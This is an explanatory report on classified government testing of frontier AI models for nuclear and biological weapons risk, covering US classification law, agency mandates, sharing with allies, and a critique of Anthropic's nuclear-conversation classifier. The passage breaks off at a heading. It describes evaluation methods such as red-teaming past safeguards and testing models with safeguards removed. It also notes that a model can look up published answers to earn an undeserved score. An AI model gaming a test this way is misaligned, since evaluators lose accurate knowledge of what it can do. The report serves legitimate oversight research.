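# Classified testing of frontier AI models for nuclear and biological risk, and whether allies can receive the results

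## What is a classified evaluation of an AI model, and why is it secret?

A classified evaluation is a test of an AI model in which a government protects one or more of the questions, grading, results and testing location as a state secret. Governments run these tests to learn whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Much of the knowledge they need to judge a model's answers is already secret, so the test falls under the rules that govern those secrets. These rules, which were written long before the models existed, also determine who may receive the results, including whether allied governments may.

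### Models, tests and testers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though no fixed line defines the category. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests such models, concentrates on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute predicts which systems those will be using the amount of computing power used to train them as a rough guide, and acknowledges that this could miss a dangerous system.

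A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which may be much more than its developer lets the public do with it. The cheapest kind is a question set. Testers question the model, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric, a list written by experts in the field of what a right answer must contain. Human experts also score answers so that the testers can check the automatic marking. Longer versions give the model tools and a task with many steps. In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model themselves to see how far it will help with a scenario and whether they can get around its safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who do a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools, such as internet search; the difference in their performance is the uplift. It would be unsafe to ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they do harmless substitute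 tasks, and someone then has to show that results on those tasks predict results on the real one.

UK AISI says a round of automated tests, including checking and reporting, takes one to two weeks, while full red-teaming or an uplift study takes several weeks. It warns against drawing strong claims from the automated tests alone. Any score is also only a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better prompt, some extra training or the removal of safeguards might produce a higher one. Evaluators therefore ask companies for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

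UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, are the best-known AI institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes CAISI's mandate as reoriented around national security. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, states that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. UK AISI considers the science too young to certify models as safe, so it does not do so. It reports its findings to the company and the government, and publishes some of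 them. For nuclear risk, however, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, leads testing in the United States, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*.

### How classification works

A government classifies information when it officially decides that disclosure would harm the country. The main American rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets three levels by the harm an official expects from a leak: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may receive secrets up to a stated level. To see a particular secret, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning a task that requires it. UK AISI applies the same principle to the commercial secrets it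 holds by dividing its staff into groups with different access, each with a list of names.

Cleared staff read and discuss secrets in guarded rooms and store them on computers cut off from the public internet. A tester who types a secret question into an ordinary chatbot sends it to a company's servers. Testers must therefore either leave secret questions out or run the model on a system the government has approved for secrets. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with developers support the second option, testing in classified environments.

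American law has two kinds of secret that matter here. Restricted Data covers information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and on special nuclear material. This information is secret by statute unless the government declassifies it. National security information is secret because an authorised official has classified it under an executive order.

Information becomes classified as national security information only when an official decides to classify it, and officials can do this only for information that the government owns, produces or controls. Restricted Data needs no such decision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information fitting the definition is Restricted Data until the Energy Department's director of classification rules on it. The category can even cover information that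 a private party generated without a government contract, but only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy applies it in writing. A foreign government can receive Restricted Data only under separate legal conditions.

Biology has no equivalent category. To protect a finding about biological weapons, officials use the executive order. It lists weapons of mass destruction among the subjects they may classify, but bars them from classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security". A biological result is therefore secret only if an official decides to classify it, whereas a nuclear result may be secret before anyone has looked at it.

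### Five things that can be secret

A classified evaluation has at least five parts that can be secret, and they do not all have the same owner.

One reason to keep the test questions secret is that they can show what the testers think is important, and a list shows this better than a single question. Both sets of American rules allow officials to classify a compilation of harmless items. For Restricted Data, the selection, arrangement or completeness of many unclassified pieces can be enough to justify classification, and the questions in a good exam are deliberately selected. Testers also have a reason to hide questions that is unrelated to the state. OpenAI's *Deep research*, the safety report for a web-browsing model released in February 2025, describes how a model can look up published answers and so earn a score it does not deserve.

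An evaluation also needs reference answers to mark replies against, and on weapon design the authoritative answers are Restricted Data. OpenAI tested a model without them, using 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a second set on expert knowledge that was unclassified but possibly sensitive. In its report, OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully assist in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon. It added that using no classified information had limited its ability to assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department. That model is now old, but the limitation comes from the law and still applies to tests of newer ones.

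The questions and answers rest on threat intelligence about who might want such a weapon, what they already know and where they get stuck. A score means little without it, because a model that explains a procedure to a beginner is alarming if beginners are the worry but unremarkable if the only plausible culprits are trained scientists. UK AISI acknowledges that detailed modelling of this kind often requires "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and about threat actors", but does not say how much of that information is classified. Presumably a good deal of it is, since the American order also covers intelligence sources and methods.

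The result of an evaluation can itself be secret. The clearest public example concerns hacking rather than nuclear or biological weapons. In June 2026 the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects secret government systems, decides which models cross that threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that "covered frontier model" has no public definition and that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

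A result may also be unpublished without being classified, and outsiders can easily confuse the two. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reported in June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while it continued testing internally. A pause on publication does not make a report classified, so CAISI could in principle still give one to a foreign partner if its superiors agreed, without any of the procedures that a classified report would need.

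The last part is the model itself, which is usually a company secret rather than a state secret. Developers protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and often keep a new model's existence secret. UK AISI gives a code name to each main AI company and another to each pre-release test. The developer decides who gets access to the model, so an allied institute may be able to get the model even though it cannot get the American answer key.

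Because the parts of an evaluation have different owners, some can be shared while others cannot. When NNSA worked with the AI company Anthropic on a filter for nuclear conversations, the agency could not share classified information and the company could not share user data. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level the company's staff could receive, and the two sides then tested the filter on invented conversations.

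### Why a grade can give something away

The reason for keeping a test secret is clear when its questions or answers are secret, but less clear when both are public.

In a hypothetical case, two published books disagree about how one step in making a weapon works. A tester with access only to public sources asks a model which book is right, and the model picks the second. Everything so far is public. Then a cleared expert marks the answer correct. That mark reveals something new, because anyone who sees it learns that the second book agrees with what the government knows and that the first is wrong about this step.

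Publishing only a model's total score can still reveal information about the answer key. Ten either-or questions have 1,024 possible answer keys. If the questions and the model are both public, anyone can put the questions to the model and record its answers. A published score of ten out of ten then leaves only one possible key, while a score of seven leaves 120. The score of another model that gave different answers would reduce that number further.

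The Energy Department addresses the human version of this problem by forbidding cleared people to confirm the technical accuracy of published material that is, or might be, Restricted Data. The department's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a forbidden "comment" as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate classified information or confirm its classified nature or its accuracy. Cleared staff may collect articles about nuclear weapons, but they may not keep a collection made up only of the articles that contain classified information. If they annotate an article to show that a classified passage is accurate, they must submit the annotated copy for review and protect it accordingly. Answering nine questions and saying "no comment" to the tenth can also count as a comment, because it suggests that the tenth answer is classified, so the department suggests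 a stock refusal for the whole subject.

A grader who writes "correct" beside a model's answer does much the same thing as that annotator. The department wrote the bulletin for books, articles and web pages, so applying it to a chatbot's output requires a small inference.

An earlier test of this kind used people instead of an AI model. In the 1960s the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which physicists tried to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), from a research group that collects declassified documents, recounts that two of them, Dobson and Selden, had a design after three "man-years" of work, and that anything they developed was secret by law from the moment it existed, even though their sources were public.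 It also reports that they did not learn whether the design could work until after their final briefing. Press articles based on interviews with the participants later reported that it would have. The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995, but the historical blog post *Weekly Document 8* (2012) found that every part that should show whether the government thought the design would work was still blacked out. In one sentence that was left readable, the reviewers noted that the laboratory's calculations, made with computer codes the physicists did not have, disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers.

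Officials don't have to classify everything about an evaluation. They may not classify information to prevent embarrassment, and they must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be secret. For nuclear information, they must also consider whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would look foolish. If only part of a document is secret, the rules encourage them to move that part into a classified addendum and let the rest circulate. Officials may therefore be able to release a broad verdict, such as "this model offers no meaningful help", even when they can't release the test questions and the model's graded answers. Another institute would need those questions and answers to check the verdict or run the same test on the next model.

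### What a partner government lacks

A government that has built nuclear weapons is best placed to judge whether a model's advice on building them is any good, but the secrecy of that knowledge restricts what it can tell anyone. An ally without a weapons programme can ask the same model the same questions, but it cannot tell which answers are right. It needs only its partner's assessment of the answers, which may itself be classified. The problem is milder in biology, where far more of the underlying science is public, but it recurs whenever a result relies on intelligence about what particular actors are trying to do.

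Allies cannot yet be sure what they are asking for. The June 2026 order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to their most capable models and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive them next. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the administration planned to show the finished framework only to participating companies. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not reply.

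## Who runs classified AI testing in the United States, and under what authority?

Three agencies stand out in the public record of US government testing. NNSA leads on nuclear weapons, the NSA on hacking, and CAISI on most other dangers, including biological weapons. President Biden set out this division in National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, with tasks and deadlines for each agency. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, and the two documents on AI and security that he signed that month do not mention nuclear or biological weapons. The agencies can still test models for both, but no public order of comparable force now requires them to.

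An agency does not need a special order to examine a model that a company provides voluntarily. An analysis on Lawfare, a website about national security law, concluded that existing authorities would allow a voluntary testing period run through CAISI, but that the legal basis for forcing companies to submit to vetting was unclear. A written mandate still matters because it makes someone responsible for doing the test by a certain date and reporting the result to a named person.

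### Memorandum 25

Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October 2024. It divides testing by subject and by whether it is classified. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would lead voluntary unclassified testing of models before their release, on subjects including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and models' ability to act on their own. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk, and other agencies would develop voluntary classified testing in their own areas of expertise. The table lists the main testing tasks, with deadlines calculated from the number of days the memorandum allowed.

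| Due date | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA | Develop classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks |
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Seek to develop classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological risk |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two unreleased frontier models, including for help with biological and chemical weapons |
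| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Energy Department | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Energy Department, Homeland Security and AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests |
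| 21 July 2025 (270 days), then at least yearly | Energy Department and AI Safety Institute, separately | Report findings to the President |

The nuclear task was the most detailed. NNSA's facilities had to be able to run tests "using restricted data and relevant classified threat information". The agency also had to write automated tests and update them regularly, develop an interface for human red-teamers, and work out how to move models into the facilities quickly and securely, both technically and legally. The models could be government-owned, company-owned, or open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights.

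Once NNSA had a model at the right classification level, the Energy Department had 30 days to finish its initial evaluation. It had to test the model without significantly modifying it and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve its performance. The yearly assessment for the President had to include recommendations for any corrective action, including steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. The drafters apparently expected that a model might produce nuclear secrets, which could create legal as well as safety problems for its developer.

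The chemical and biological tasks were more tentative. Biden committed the government to "advance classified evaluations" of models' capacity to create such threats, but the first step was only a roadmap. It had to cover which tests to run and in what order, how to protect classified information, and how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for work on offensive chemical or biological weapons, which international treaties ban. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret results, while the Energy Department's pilot project would supply experts and secure facilities. No single agency had charge of classified biological testing, as NNSA clearly did of the nuclear work.

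The memorandum also required any agency that tested a model to send the results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute would tell the developer about serious dangers. The section on testing contained no similar instruction to share results with foreign governments. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the White House told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to review their rules on using AI, taking account of "barriers to sharing AI models and related insights with allies and partners". That review concerned the agencies' own use of AI, so it would not necessarily have covered a nuclear test result held by NNSA.

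Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum that day, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, but left the memorandum itself in place for more than sixteen months. It is unclear how many of the tasks the agencies completed. NNSA worked with Anthropic on a filter for nuclear conversations, but this does not show that it met the memorandum's deadlines.

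### TRAINS and CAISI's agreements

The AI Safety Institute began putting the memorandum into practice within a month. On 20 November 2024 it announced the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The members would jointly develop test methods and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. Each member contributes its own experts and infrastructure, so secret results probably stay under the control of the agency that produced them, even when the whole taskforce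 has discussed them.

The institute remained central to this work when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Lutnick presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He also said CAISI would evaluate commercial AI systems and ensure they met national security standards.

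On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's evaluations, so a nuclear or intelligence specialist could in principle work on a company's model through CAISI. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, but this does not show that any such tests have taken place. NIST did not name a facility for classified testing or say which risks CAISI would test for there.

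CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the director's job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and resigned in July, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press story, based on unnamed sources, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story raised concerns about the centre's independence.

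### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Trump's order of 2 June favoured the NSA, at least for testing hacking capabilities.

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to build the classified benchmark: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They had to consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The Energy Department is not on the list of those they had to consult, but they could also coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate".

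The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model could therefore be highly capable in biology and still not count as a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities were not advanced enough. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this section to create any mandatory licence or permit for AI models.

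Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The order is less clear about who decides when it is "appropriate" to share an assessment. In a 26 June letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd (2026) interpreted it as giving the director that decision too. If he is right, a researcher who wants a result needs the agreement of the head of an intelligence agency, regardless of CAISI's or the Treasury's views.

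The order also does not mention allies, either as recipients of results or as trusted partners. The trusted-partner scheme's stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service cites infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. Nothing in the text excludes foreign governments, but an allied institute would have no explicit provision to rely on.

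### NSPM-11

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The replacement deals mainly with how the military and the intelligence agencies should buy, use and secure AI. It contains no instruction to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Trump did not address it to the Commerce Secretary, and it mentions neither CAISI nor TRAINS.

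NSPM-11 provides for some testing, but for purposes other than assessing weapons risks. Agencies must test the AI systems they adopt for reliability and security. The Defense Department, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. They could write these "at appropriate classification levels", and officials would review them before any publication. The memorandum also told the Energy Department and other agencies to form partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI from theft. These partnerships could include joint red-teaming exercises. A test method written for one of these purposes might also work for weapons risks, but the memorandum does not require anyone to use it that way.

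NSPM-11 requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens the United States. The Secretary of State must then develop a strategy to "engage with allies and partners and share findings" from that analysis, as appropriate. Those findings might include an assessment of a Chinese model's ability to help with biological weapons, but they would not include a classified evaluation of an American company's model, even though many of the most capable models are American.

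Trump also promised a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It could contain nuclear or biological testing tasks. Memorandum 25 also had a classified annex, but its public text included the nuclear and biological tasks. If similar tasks now exist only in an annex, outsiders cannot check their deadlines or find out which agency holds the results.

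### What remains of the nuclear and biological mandate

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is probably the clearest public statement that still stands. It lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons among areas where powerful models may create new risks, and it recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with developers and other expert agencies. That gives CAISI political backing for biological tests. But the plan only makes recommendations, and it does not recreate the Energy Department's 30-day evaluations or its yearly nuclear assessment for the President.

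Congress does not seem to have required AI models to be tested for nuclear or biological risk. In its July 2026 overview, the Congressional Research Service treated federal requirements to test models before release as an option for lawmakers, citing a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. The overview mentions no defence authorisation act that orders nuclear or biological testing. However, it is short and focuses on the June order, so some other law could contain a relevant clause.

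The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still protects Restricted Data, and testing AI models for nuclear risk with such data would be hard in practice without the Energy Department. This helps explain why NNSA can remain the lead agency without Memorandum 25. But the Act doesn't require the department to test AI models.

The newest body in the field is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle advanced AI. At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The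 report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, "biosecurity and dual-use applications", and the control of models. This puts biological risk back on a public White House list, but nuclear risk could be included only under "dual-use". The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, and commissioning the report does not order any testing for these risks.

Nuclear and biological testing therefore appears to rest on the agencies' general powers and the companies' consent, and perhaps also on secret instructions. Memorandum 25 required NNSA to send its test results to the AI Safety Institute, as far as classification allowed, but that duty ended with the memorandum. CAISI is the natural American contact for a foreign AI institute, but no public rule now entitles it to see NNSA's findings or pass them on to allies.

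### The publication halt and the unreleased framework

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, it emerged that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal story. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials believed that the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. It is unclear whether officials have since lifted the pause.

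An official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework the order called for was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House nevertheless kept the framework from the public.

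The next day it told major developers that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Agencies can still test these models, since they can download them without asking the developer, and CAISI had already published evaluations of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the exclusion means the programme gives the government no early access to open-weight models, whose release developers can't reverse.

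Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". He did not say which companies were cooperating, or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that his remarks did not establish that the voluntary programme was fully operating. "Access" could also mean that the NSA uses a model for its own work, which would not show whether the agency tests models.

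The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for more information under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. The lawsuit came amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The group reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents in a letter from Cairncross's office, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

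### The dispute over secrecy

There is a good case for keeping the cyber benchmark secret. If the NSA published its threshold, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it, and foreign intelligence services could learn which hacking abilities the agency considers dangerous. A detailed report on a new model's strengths could also help attackers choose their tools. Companies also have reason to want discretion, because they would be handing over unreleased products. The order includes a promise to protect their confidential information and intellectual property. Even Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, calls the NSA's expertise "critical" and warns that adversaries could steal or tamper with American technology.

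These reasons apply to test questions, thresholds and some results, but it's harder to see how they apply to an unclassified framework that presumably describes procedures. Cairncross has argued that ordinary regulation would be out of date within 48 hours and that the government needs a "flexible, adaptable structure" for exchanging information with companies. That is a reason to revise the rules often, which the government could also do if it published them.

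Budd mainly objects to losing CAISI's public findings. He argues that open results help researchers outside government, and he cites CAISI's work on the security weaknesses of DeepSeek's models, which warned American businesses away from unsafe products. He asks the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible". This leaves room for classified work, so it is compatible with most of the security case. Publication also helps allies in a way Budd does not discuss. Any foreign institute can read a public report without a clearance or a security agreement, so the pause closed the easiest way for CAISI's findings to reach allies.

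Other critics object to the power that the order gives the NSA. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained of "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest", in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He argued that a developer can't refuse the label of "covered frontier model", even if it refuses to give the government access. The label creates no legal duty, but it may still worry companies because the government has other ways to pressure them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

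The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes keeping the benchmark classified but having the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in both AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

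This would probably catch technical mistakes, which are a serious risk when only a few people can see a test. It would do less to ensure independence from the government, because the Defense Department funds these centres and the NSA is part of that department. The NSA also may not be the best judge of how widely others should be able to use a model that it wants to use for hacking. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

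The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the Trump administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August.

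The task force has since moved towards some outside checking. On 3 December its leaders and the heads of AI companies set deadlines for four goals of an accord that Trump and AI executives signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that one goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is not binding, and auditors would need security clearances and the government's permission to examine the NSA's benchmark or the results of any classified test.

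## How has nuclear risk been tested, and what did the tests find?

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risk in April 2024, in a computing environment approved for Top Secret information. Neither the agency nor the company has published what the models could do, but they have published figures for a filter that came out of the tests and flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The most detailed public results on nuclear risk come from an Amazon study. The model tested did not materially help people plan how to smuggle nuclear material, but it did help them plan a radiological attack.

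### From red-teaming to a filter

The first model tested was Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) reports that NNSA's specialists red-teamed it to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and believed it was the first frontier model to run in a top secret environment. Testers could therefore have used secret questions and reference answers, but neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said whether they did.

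NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024, in a pilot due to end in February 2025. WIRED reported in 2025 that the agency had tested successive Claude models in its secure cloud, and Anthropic said in August 2025 that the evaluations were continuing.

After about a year of red-teaming, the two sides also began developing a way to monitor for misuse. NNSA used its testers' findings to write a list of indicators that distinguish questions about developing weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, according to WIRED. Recipients of such documents must generally limit who sees them but do not need a security clearance to read them, so the list could also be a model for sharing findings with allies.

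Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. To test it, the company took example prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them all through the classifier. NNSA then checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. In its account, Anthropic does not mention keeping back fresh prompts for a final test. If the published figures come from prompts that also guided the adjustments, they probably make the classifier look somewhat more accurate than it is.

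### What the classifier's numbers can show

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. There were more than 300 prompts, according to an Anthropic spokesperson cited in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Anthropic did not say how many prompts were harmless, but its percentages allow an estimate. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones. About 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must therefore have been harmful, and about 27% harmless. A test with the numbers below would fit all the published figures.

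| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The claim of no false alarms therefore probably rests on fewer than 100 harmless prompts. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none out of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5%, the usual statistical cutoff, when *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. With 85 prompts, the limit is 3.5%, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 29.

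A false-alarm rate at the top of that range would cause trouble on a large service. If people had a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 harmful ones, the classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones but also flag about 35,000 harmless ones, so fewer than three flags in every thousand would be correct. The true rate may be far lower, but 85 prompts are too few to show that. Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate was below one in 10,000. Even at that rate, the million harmless conversations could produce up to 100 false alarms, about as many as the correct flags.

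This calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts, and some did not. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing those events, although Anthropic had taken the clean test result to suggest that it would not flag legitimate discussions. Anthropic found that a second system, which summarises and reviews many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The company hasn't published a false-alarm rate for real use.

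There is even less evidence on how well the classifier catches people with bad intentions. Anthropic's main example is that it flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That was a fair surprise test, but the prompts were deliberately concerning, and someone who really wanted a weapon would presumably try to sound like a student. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* noted that the classifier was running on only a limited amount of Claude traffic when the company announced it in August 2025.

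### What remains secret about the models

Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because they were sensitive, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that those groups could do their own testing. The public still does not know whether any Claude model gave accurate answers about secret aspects of weapon design, whether newer models did better than older ones, how much the models added to what a determined person could find in a library, or what result NNSA would consider dangerous.

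The classifier is weak evidence on these questions. A company would want one if the tests had gone badly, but might also want one as a precaution against later models. The indicators show which conversations NNSA considers worrying, not whether Claude gave useful answers in them.

NNSA's silence is also hard to interpret. If officials announced that three models gave "no meaningful help" and declined to comment on a fourth, people would infer that the fourth did help. The agency therefore has a reason to say nothing about any model, even the harmless ones.

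Anthropic's own safety reports do not fill the gap. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it focused on biological risks and relied on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. It still had a threshold covering all four, which a model would cross by substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for instance through new designs or much faster work. Anthropic judged that current models did not reach this threshold, but called its work on this kind of threat preliminary.

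Anthropic's main weapons thresholds no longer cover nuclear weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has thresholds and test results for chemical and biological weapons only. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three kinds of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. These reports contain a good deal of information about the models' abilities in virology but almost none about nuclear weapons. Anthropic may have decided that nuclear risk is less pressing, or it may be leaving the subject to the government.

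### How much could a model add?

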